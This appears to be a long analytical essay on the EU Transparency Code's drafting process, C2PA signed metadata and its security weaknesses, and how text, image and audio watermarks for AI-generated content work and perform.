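Thirteen experts drafted the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code in four working groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants at the opening session on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The final code was due in May, but the experts published it on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

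Companies that develop general-purpose models had additional workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, and the Commission's timetable lists a fourth round for March 2025. The Commission said these companies were the code's "main addressees" and that their workshops would inform each round of drafting. It also said the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions.

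In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this arrangement gave large technology companies privileged access. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. It reports that fifteen of the companies invited to the provider workshops, nearly half the total, were from the US. Around 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes.

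In the larger meetings, the groups said, participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies.

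Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the provider workshops, a channel most participants could not use. The Commission's argument about the main addressees is a better defence. The chairs needed to know whether the companies could carry out the measures, and a meeting with several hundred people is a poor place to discuss the details of a model.

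That defence justifies separate technical meetings, but not withholding the minutes or leaving other groups without comparable meetings until late in the process. The chairs partly answered the complaint when they published the third draft. According to the European Commission (2025), they planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. Corporate Europe Observatory confirms that a civil society workshop took place. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said participants were told there that only minor changes were still possible.

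Some companies thought the process was biased in the other direction. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised the draft as overly prescriptive and described members of civil society as leading the working groups. Google was right about the numbers, but they don't measure influence when some participants meet the chairs privately and others vote on questions.

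The schedule drew complaints from others besides campaigners. Minutes from the European Commission (2025) record that members of the AI Board welcomed the third draft, but several asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council was also a source for the campaigners' report, so its position is less independent of that report than the board members' requests are.

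It is harder to show that access changed the text. The campaigners' best example is large-scale, illegal discrimination, which the second draft listed among the risks providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for potential consideration. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies "got their way".

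The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied a common source, but it does not show that their request caused the change. In the third draft, the chairs asked providers to consider such risks if they were specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", a phrase from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs might have narrowed the list because they found the legal argument persuasive, whoever made it. Still, the request was specific and came before the change, and the companies had direct access to the chairs. Influence is therefore considerably more plausible here than for any single change to the Transparency Code.

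The copyright chapter followed a similar pattern. Google and Microsoft objected to measures that, in their view, reversed the burden of proof. The third draft replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Rightsholders had asked for stronger rules, so on this point the text moved towards the companies' position. The investigation covers only the first three drafts because it appeared more than two months before the final code.

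Lawmakers also worried about the direction of the drafts. Fortune (2025) reported in March that politicians who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. A member of the European Parliament later complained about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, and the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

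Companies would have had some leverage even without private meetings, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. One civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Meta refused to sign the final GPAI Code, so the drafters did not meet all of its demands, but the threat of refusal could still have influenced the text. Companies had the same leverage over the Transparency Code, which may explain some of the flexibility in the final version.

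The campaigners also complained about the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award and that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The think tank's paying members included Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies. The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

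The business ties are well documented, but their effect on the code is not. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments. A biased summary could have affected what the chairs read, though the campaigners give no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

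The published procedure for the Transparency Code avoided some of these problems. The European Commission released the minutes and list of participants from the November workshops. Providers, campaigners and academics attended the same sessions. Comment periods were also longer than the two weeks allowed for written comments after GPAI Code meetings.

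## Recording origin in the file: signed metadata and the C2PA specification

The first kind of mark in the European Commission's Transparency Code is signed metadata, a time-stamped statement, stored in the file, that AI generated or altered the content. Sub-measure 1.1.1 also requires signatories to keep their signing keys secret, unless the setting makes that impossible, for instance because the system runs on the user's own computer.

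The code doesn't name a product for this, but IPTC, a standards body for the press, concludes that "the only technology that meets these criteria is C2PA". IPTC has a stake in that conclusion, because C2PA's records use IPTC's vocabulary to describe how an image was made.

A lab could satisfy sub-measure 1.1.1 by inventing its own metadata format, writing "AI-generated" into it, signing it with its own key and adding the time. But a private format would fail Measure 3.4, which requires signatories to adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata so that anyone can read the marks. Older formats for photo metadata, such as Exif, are established, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that anyone can edit this metadata because it carries no cryptographic signature.

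C2PA's format is signed and established, and C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. IPTC is therefore right in practice, although a rival signed format could qualify if enough companies adopted it. The experts who drafted the code set the metadata's properties and in effect left the choice of format to an industry consortium.

### How a Content Credential works

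In C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, an assertion is a single statement about a file, such as which camera took a picture or what someone did to it. Software in the camera, editor or image generator collects the assertions and lists them in a claim.

One assertion must tie the record to the content. It contains a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the file's data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash. The software then signs the claim with a private key. Together, the assertions, claim and signature form a Content Credential, or a "manifest" in C2PA's technical terms.

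If someone retouches a picture without changing its Content Credential, a validator (a program that checks these records) recalculates the picture's hash and finds that it no longer matches the one in the assertion. The forger could write the new hash into the assertion, but the claim contains a hash of each assertion, so the assertion would no longer match the claim. Correcting the claim as well would break the signature, which only the holder of the private key can replace.

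The forger's last option is to sign the whole record again with a different key. The validator must therefore identify the key's owner, using a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for cameras and software, and the validator checks whether the signer's certificate leads back to one of them.

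C2PA keeps another list for authorities that issue timestamps. Certificates expire, but a trusted timestamp can show that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. According to C2PA, this lets validators keep checking a record indefinitely.

Editing software adds a new Content Credential and keeps the old one. The new credential refers to the earlier version of the file as an "ingredient", so a picture that has passed through several programs can carry a chain of credentials. The chain is usually inside the file, but it can also be in a separate file or online.

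### One image from generator to viewer

C2PA published guidance for AI tools on 30 July 2026, three days before Article 50 began to apply. Suppose a designer generates a street scene, uses AI to remove a tree from the background, and then corrects the colours by hand. The table shows the main fields the software would write at each step, following the examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026).

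| Field | Generation | AI removes the tree | Colour correction by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | "c2pa.created" | "c2pa.opened", with a link to the generated image | "c2pa.opened", with a link to the AI-edited image |
| Next action | None | "c2pa.edited" | "c2pa.edited" |
| Digital source type | "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" | "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" | "humanEdits" |
| Software | Generator's name and version | Editor's name and version | Editor's name and version |
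| Time | Time of generation | Time of the edit | Time of the edit |
| Area changed | Not needed | A rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels | Not needed |
| Hash | Of the generated image | Of the image without the tree | Of the final image |

The digital source type gives the information the code requires. IPTC defines the possible values, and "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model created the whole item without directly using existing media. A person who opens the final picture in a validator can see all three steps, and the program can draw a box around where the tree used to be.

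After the colour correction, the newest record lists only a human edit, and the statement that AI made the picture is in the earlier records. An app that displayed only the newest record would therefore omit the picture's AI origin, which is what Article 50(2) is about.

C2PA's guidance is also inconsistent about AI edits. One example gives an AI-altered image the value for composites, as in the table. Another uses "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for an existing file enhanced with AI, although C2PA defines that value as media made entirely by a model. Two engineers could follow the guidance and describe the same edit differently. The legal effect is small, since Article 50(2) covers both generated and manipulated content, but viewing software might label a retouched photograph as wholly synthetic. C2PA says the specification takes precedence over the guidance.

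C2PA's minimum record for a generated image contains more information than the code's. It includes the software's name and the time of creation, and the signing certificate identifies the signer, so a lab that follows C2PA gives most of the details that the code makes optional. The record also covers much of what California requires, and C2PA lets a lab add its own field for the unique identifier the state also requires.

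Labs can also add an "AI disclosure" assertion, which must give the type of model and can include the model's name and how closely a human supervised the work. The record can include the prompt, any reference images and the random seed as well. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get the prompt author's consent before including them.

### What a valid signature proves

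A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the signed record and shows which key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises that the signature does not certify that the assertions are true. A program can write the wrong source type by mistake, or a company can sign a claim it knows is false. Young and colleagues likewise say that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

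Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specifications should assess only whether a set of origin data is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad". The public may still think the technology does more than this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what it does.

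Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid months later. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Forgery of this kind matters more to a newspaper checking photographs than to a lab complying with Article 50(2), because the lab only has to state truthfully that its own output is synthetic. Someone who wants to pass off that output as a photograph can remove the record without breaking any cryptography, by taking a screenshot. So a picture without a Content Credential could be an ordinary photograph or an AI image whose record somebody removed.

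An accurate AI mark can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky in a genuine but embarrassing photograph. The tool would correctly record an AI edit, and the person pictured could then dismiss the photograph as fake. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which part of the picture was edited, which would make this attack less effective.

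### Keeping the record, or finding it again

Measure 1.2 of the code requires signatories to make their best efforts to preserve existing metadata. For example, if a user uploads a photograph with a Content Credential and asks an AI system to replace the background, the signatory must try to keep the old record. The European Commission's text limits this duty to what is technically feasible and to marks that open standards make recognisable. C2PA's ingredients provide a ready-made way to preserve the record, which gives signatories another reason to choose C2PA.

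Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing or tampering with the metadata. They can put this in their terms, usage policy or the system's documentation. For open-source systems, it is enough for the documentation to describe this as best practice. According to the code, signatories can't guarantee that users will obey.

Measure 1.2 is weakest on distribution. Much of the value of signed metadata depends on what platforms do with it, but the code only encourages signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve it there. A platform can therefore strip the metadata from every upload without breaking a mandatory measure, even if its owner has signed the code as an AI provider.

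C2PA partly addresses the loss of metadata with what it calls a durable Content Credential. The lab stores a copy of the record in an online repository and hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a platform deletes the metadata, a validator can read the identifier, look up the record and display it. C2PA added a common interface for these lookups in version 2.2 of its specification, in May 2025.

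A validator can also use a fingerprint to find the record, by searching the repository for a close match. This doesn't require the lab to alter the picture. But fingerprints are not unique, so the search may return the record of a similar picture. Young and colleagues consider fingerprinting unsuitable for high-confidence results and expensive at scale, though useful to human investigators. They prefer a watermark that leads to a securely signed record.

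A recovered record is weaker proof of origin than an intact file. If the platform has compressed the picture, the record's hash won't match it, so only the watermark or fingerprint links the two. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* refers to earlier work in which attackers used this kind of link to give their own content another file's legitimate history. It is also unclear who should run the repositories, and Young and colleagues call for research into both central and decentralised ones.

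### Who controls the specification

C2PA launched in February 2021. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives industry groups a legal structure. The first steering members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that authenticates photographs. According to C2PA's *Membership*, the steering committee now consists of Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic.

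The charter sets three levels of membership. Steering members govern the project and approve the final text of each specification. General members, such as Nikon, Samsung, ElevenLabs and the Associated Press, can vote in the working groups that write the drafts but not on the steering committee. The hundreds of contributors can join working groups that the committee opens to them but cannot take part in formal votes. Steering and general members pay sponsorship fees and must also join the Linux Foundation, which supports open technology projects.

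The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the active members, with one vote per company. If all eleven take part, nine must agree, so any three can block a change. Members may not make the discussions public without approval, so it is about as hard for outsiders to learn who argued for what as it is with the European standards committee for AI.

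The European Commission lists four C2PA steering members, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories of the Transparency Code. It also lists Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which don't appear at any level on C2PA's membership page. These three labs have promised to use an established standard for signed metadata but have no vote on C2PA's, the only obvious candidate.

Companies can use the C2PA specification for free, because C2PA's technical working group publishes the text under an open licence and its members agree to license the patents needed to implement it without royalties. However, a member can exclude particular patents by giving written notice before the committee approves a text. The notice has to identify the patents or the affected part of the draft, which gives other companies some warning.

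The consortium made its main design choices well before the AI Act became law in 2024. The working group's charter already called for engineers to define statements about a file, group them into claims, protect them from tampering, recover records that had become separated from their files and set up a system of trust. The charter gave camera information and editing history as examples of what to record, and did not mention AI.

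C2PA's founders mainly wanted to help honest publishers prove where their material came from, and Young and colleagues describe the disclosure of AI content as a later, expanded use. This probably explains why the metadata is so easy to remove. A newspaper that wants readers to trust its photographs has no reason to delete its own records, but someone spreading a deepfake does. The experts who drafted the code in 2025 and 2026 faced this weakness and required a watermark as well as the metadata.

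Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, added live video and a way to embed records in unstructured text files. The text feature is somewhat at odds with the code's exemption of plain text from signed metadata. Text files are easier to handle than text copied out of a chat window, but the exemption may be harder to defend if C2PA's method is widely adopted. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, and C2PA's July guidance for AI tools refers to it.

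### Security flaws and the conformance programme

C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that create or check Content Credentials, and publishes a register of approved products and certificate authorities. Since version 2.3, as Young and colleagues explain, the programme has also set security levels for signing certificates, so a validator can distinguish a key stored in well-protected hardware from one stored in an ordinary app.

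Golaszewski and colleagues, including researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, are much more critical. They analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested several validators. They found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, that nobody examines the product's functions or source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators.

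The most serious finding by Golaszewski and colleagues is that the specification makes it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so a forger with a stolen or misused key may go undetected, as happened with the Nikon image. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because the permitted method involves asking an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal something about what the user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could reveal less by downloading a list of all revoked certificates, but the specification forbids that method.

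An attacker can also replace a file's timestamp. The timestamp protects the signature, which protects the content, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The researchers removed the original timestamp and attached another, and the validators didn't detect the change. Trusted timestamps are optional, which weakens C2PA's assurance that records remain valid indefinitely. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The Transparency Code requires a timestamp but doesn't require it to come from an independent authority, so each lab decides whether to use one.

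Golaszewski and colleagues judge C2PA against five goals, only two of which C2PA claims to meet. One of the other three is that validators should agree. It seems fair to hold C2PA to this, because its own design goals include different products working together "without ambiguity". Another goal is that validators should detect a change to any part of the file, which goes beyond what C2PA promises.

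C2PA (2025) defends its general approach by saying that it uses established, "battle-tested" technologies wherever possible. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is sound but find faults in how C2PA combines these technologies. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Using C2PA to state that a lab's own picture is synthetic carries less risk, so the findings are not a strong reason for labs to avoid it when marking their output.

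### Privacy and small toolmakers

A record of a picture's history can expose the person who made the picture. For example, a photographer documenting police violence may want to prove that an image is genuine without revealing a name or location. C2PA strongly encourages developers to let creators decide whether to include certain data, and its format allows someone to redact an assertion as long as the record shows that it was redacted.

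This flexibility weakens security. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts the location in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, so that the user can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. They suggest handling redactions with additional signatures, which would protect the location until the user removes it.

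The code's rule against removing metadata also raises a privacy problem. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation and general member of C2PA, asked the drafters to let signatories delete personal information from the metadata if the person concerned requested it or if the metadata didn't need it. The final Measure 1.2 has no explicit exception for this, but it allows changes for "legitimate processing", with security audits and research as examples. Signatories must still follow EU data protection law, which gives people rights over their data, but a cautious company would have found WITNESS's wording easier to apply. The code does encourage signatories to keep personal details in a separate part of the metadata from the AI statement.

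For small toolmakers, the difficulty is getting their credentials trusted. Anyone can read the specification and write software that produces a correctly formed Content Credential, and C2PA's stated aim is a system that a wide range of individuals and organisations can use. But validators are designed to trust signers whose certificates lead back to the trust list. Since version 2.2, the list has applied only to certificates issued specifically for signing these claims, so a developer can't use an ordinary one. The cost of being trusted therefore depends partly on what the listed authorities charge, and an open licence doesn't reduce those charges.

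The new security levels could widen this gap. Young and colleagues recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results, and they don't think conventional offline devices can produce such results without secure hardware. They also urge the industry to keep people from dismissing genuine material merely because it lacks secure records. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's first chair, co-wrote the report, so its recommendation may well influence validators. The Transparency Code is more lenient, since it excuses signatories from protecting the key where a system runs locally and can't keep one safe. A small developer could therefore comply with the code's metadata rule and still find that popular validators don't display its mark.

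## Marking the content itself: watermarks for text, images and sound

The Transparency Code requires a watermark alongside signed metadata for most content because metadata is easily lost. Besides screenshots, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploading a picture, resizing it and changing its format as ways to lose the metadata. A watermark usually holds far less information than a Content Credential, but it is more likely to survive until someone checks the content.

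Plain text gets only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. The European Commission counts a chatbot's answer as plain text when it appears in the chat, but if the chatbot delivers the same answer as a Word document, the provider must also add signed metadata.

The code therefore relies on watermarking alone for text, the medium with the least room for a watermark. A digital photograph has millions of pixels, and software can change each one slightly without anyone noticing. A 150-word answer has only about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the only way to change a token is to replace it with a different one.

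### How a secret key replaces chance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the choice rarely matters to the reader.

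A text watermark changes the source of the randomness used to choose each token. The software puts a secret key and the last few tokens through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. That number influences or determines which token comes next. Because the preceding tokens are still in the text, anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the choices follow the key more often than chance would explain. This check doesn't require running the language model.

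Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method of this kind in 2022. The seed gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the seed gives them 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or 0.41, so the software picks "grey". Over many seeds, it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time.

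To check a text, the detector recalculates the number r that each chosen token had. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and tend to be closer to 1 in marked text. The drawback is that a model given the same prompt repeatedly will tend to give the same answer unless the lab varies the key, because the key and the preceding words completely determine each choice of token.

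### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's method for text, SynthID-Text, leaves some of the ordinary randomness in place. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. The seed gives every token a bit, 0 or 1, with equal chance. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them up and keeps the one with the higher bit in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them using a fresh set of bits, repeating this until one token remains.

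A single round with two candidates shows where the signal comes from. The chance that both candidates are the same token is Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. In that case there is nothing to choose between, and the expected bit is 1/2. If the candidates differ, the winner has a 0 only when both have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected bit is 3/4. Combining the two cases gives:

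expected bit = Σp² × 1/2 + (1 − Σp²) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

Suppose Σp² averages 0.8, which is roughly its value when the most likely token has a probability of 89% and one other token has the remaining 11%. The expected bit is then 0.55. Over 200 tokens, unmarked text should have about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, and marked text about 110. The gap is 1.4 standard deviations, which is the z-score. Quadrupling the text to 800 tokens only doubles the z-score to 2.8, because the expected counts are 400 and 440 and the standard deviation is about 14.

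A detector that allows 1% false positives reports a watermark when the z-score exceeds about 2.3. The table shows how such a detector would perform on this one-round scheme when the model has only two possible tokens at each step.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Σp² | Expected bit | Average z-score, 200 tokens | Average z-score, 800 tokens | Marked texts detected, 200 tokens | Marked texts detected, 800 tokens |
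|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 89% | Over 99% |
| 89% and 11% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 18% | 69% |
| 97% and 3% | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2% | 5% |

The bottom row resembles factual text and much program code. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica". Both candidates will almost always be "Mathematica", so the key usually has no effect on the choice. Proofreading similarly leaves little signal because the model returns mostly the user's own words.

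Real schemes use many rounds to get more evidence from each token; Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30. If every round were equally strong and independent, 30 rounds would multiply the z-score by the square root of 30, raising 1.4 to 7.7 at 200 tokens. The actual gain is smaller because each round reduces the uncertainty about which token will be chosen. With two equally likely tokens, the expected bit is 0.625 in the first round. If the two tokens' bits differ, the first round shifts their probabilities to 75% and 25%, which lowers the expected bit in the second round to 0.609, averaged over all cases.

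*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this loss affects every watermark that stacks layers while preserving the model's average probabilities. It also finds that deliberately weakening the layers can make the whole watermark easier to detect, presumably because weaker layers leave more uncertainty for later ones.

Actually running a 30-round tournament would need more than a billion candidates for each token. The software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. In a test on Google's Gemma 7B model, watermarking this way increased the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

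The lab still has to choose several settings. More than two candidates per match would make the watermark stronger but distort the model's probabilities and reduce quality. Dathathri and colleagues also switch the watermark off when the same four-token context recurs, because repeated seeds can push a model into loops. Anthropic uses "a version of" SynthID-Text for Claude, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) points out that the company hasn't disclosed its context length, key schedule or rules for repeated contexts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely Claude's watermark follows the published settings.

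### Why the code exempts text under 200 tokens

The code exempts "very short text" from watermarking. Its glossary sets the limit at 200 tokens, on the grounds that current techniques can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability" but often fail on shorter text.

Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the working group on marking, has given a different reason. She said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the threshold had been discussed with major providers, according to a summary of a Euractiv report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The formula supports the glossary's reason better, because the z-score depends heavily on length, while the key influences each word choice equally in short and long texts. The summary may have compressed what she said.

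OpenAI's results for its text watermark, textGrain, allow a rough check of the length threshold. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 80% detection corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.2. If the z-score grows with the square root of length, the detector would catch about 98% of 400-token passages, slightly more than OpenAI found, and just under half of 100-token passages. By this estimate, the threshold is reasonable for ordinary prose, because detection is much worse for passages not far below it in length.

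For other kinds of text, length is a poor guide to how much watermark signal the text can hold. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. The code still requires a watermark on a 300-token proof that might hold almost no signal, but exempts a 180-token poem that might hold plenty. A length limit is useful because anyone can check it, whereas measuring how much the wording could have varied requires access to the model's probabilities.

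The glossary doesn't define a token, and each developer's software divides text differently, so the measured length of a text depends on whose software counts it. Text in a language that takes more tokens per word also reaches the limit in fewer words, so the same news summary might need a watermark in one language and not in another.

Measure 3.2 of the code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to test accuracy on texts of different lengths and subjects. The weakness on mathematics should therefore appear in their records, though the code sets no minimum score. In a May study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) likewise treated consistency across purposes and subjects as part of reliability.

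It isn't clear who first proposed a threshold of 200. OpenAI says it contributed to the code alongside hundreds of other stakeholders, but that doesn't show it suggested this number. Dathathri and colleagues had used 200-token texts in one of their comparisons in 2024, so the length was already familiar to researchers. The providers had an advantage in the discussion because only they could test unreleased watermarks on their own models. The threshold is expected to fall as methods improve, according to the glossary, which gives no date or procedure for lowering it.

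### Whether a watermark makes the writing worse

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 led to a public argument about quality. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the most prominent complaint was that marking code would unavoidably degrade it, and some commentators considered the watermark an unacceptable adulteration of the text. Uuk describes the more general argument that a watermark must, by definition, make text worse if it influences the model's choice of words.

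The watermark doesn't change the error rate on average, because the software would have made a random choice anyway. Suppose a model writing code gives the correct symbol a probability of 95% and a faulty one 5%. In a one-round tournament, the chance of the fault rises to 9.75% when the key favours the faulty symbol, falls to 0.25% when it favours the correct one, and stays at 5% when both symbols have the same bit. Averaged over all seeds, the chance is exactly 5%.

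The critics are right on a narrower point. A watermark with a fixed key could make a fault more common in one particular context and rarer in another, because the same preceding tokens always produce the same bits. Anthropic writes that the watermark isn't applied where code would otherwise break, but the published scheme has no step that detects such places and turns the watermark off. The watermark leaves them unaffected only to the extent that the model is already certain of the right token.

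The largest experiment took place in Google's Gemini chatbot. Google sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

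This is good evidence that people don't notice the watermark in everyday chat. It is weaker evidence about code, since a user may press thumbs-up before finding a subtle bug. Only responses that users chose to rate counted towards the result, so there were presumably far fewer than 20 million ratings.

Dathathri and colleagues also asked raters to compare Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either. The researchers work for Google, but they published the data from the rater study, so others can check it.

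Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect from watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but its announcement gives no figures. The Chinese-language article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested textGrain on its Astra model and found no meaningful loss on several benchmarks. Bontcheva and her vice-chair Dino Pedreschi also reject the claim that watermarking makes writing worse, though both helped write the rule they are defending.

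However, Desyatirikov cites studies in which watermarks reduced performance on practical tasks, made models worse at following instructions or changed their alignment. These studies are a good reason not to assume that every watermark is as harmless as the one in Gemini, but they don't refute Google's results, because such effects can depend on the scheme and its strength.

Outside researchers can't settle the question for Claude, because they would need access to the same model without its watermark. But OpenAI lets business customers switch the watermark on for some models, so a researcher could run the same tests with it on and off.

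The best-established drawback of watermarking text is a loss of variety. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration makes a model's different answers to the same question somewhat more alike. Most people who ask a chatbot one question will never notice this, but someone who asks for fifty product names might.

OpenAI designed textGrain to control this drawback. Xiang Li, first author on its technical report, gave 樊 a simplified example in which "warm" and "cold" each have a 50% chance. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and half lower it to 30%. The average stays at 50%, but under any single key the model's choice of word is less random.

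Entropy is a measure of that freedom. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example uses up about 12% of the freedom. The formula in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) caps this share at a value the lab chooses. A low cap preserves more variety but makes the watermark harder to detect.

### Images and sound

Image watermarks usually rely on a pair of neural networks. One makes tiny changes to pixels across the whole picture, and the other learns to recognise the pattern, even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that Google's detector can also show which parts of an edited image still carry the mark, because the pattern covers the whole picture. Audio watermarks work in much the same way, with changes to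 the sound that listeners can't hear.

Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that image watermarking changes content after the system has produced it, while SynthID-Text works as the model writes. A start-up that uses another company's model can therefore add a watermark to the images it gets back, but it can't do the same with text unless it controls how the model draws its tokens. It could replace some words with synonyms afterwards, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that this kind of editing can leave noticeable traces. A small provider thus depends heavily on whether its supplier offers a text watermark.

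### When a competitor's method becomes the norm

SynthID began as Google's technology and now marks several competitors' output. OpenAI added it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API in May 2026, and to supported audio on 31 July, two days before Article 50 began to apply. Voss lists the chipmaker Nvidia as another adopter, and Apple and ElevenLabs are also working with Google on the technology. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models launched from 2 August, and planned to add watermarking to older models over the following months.

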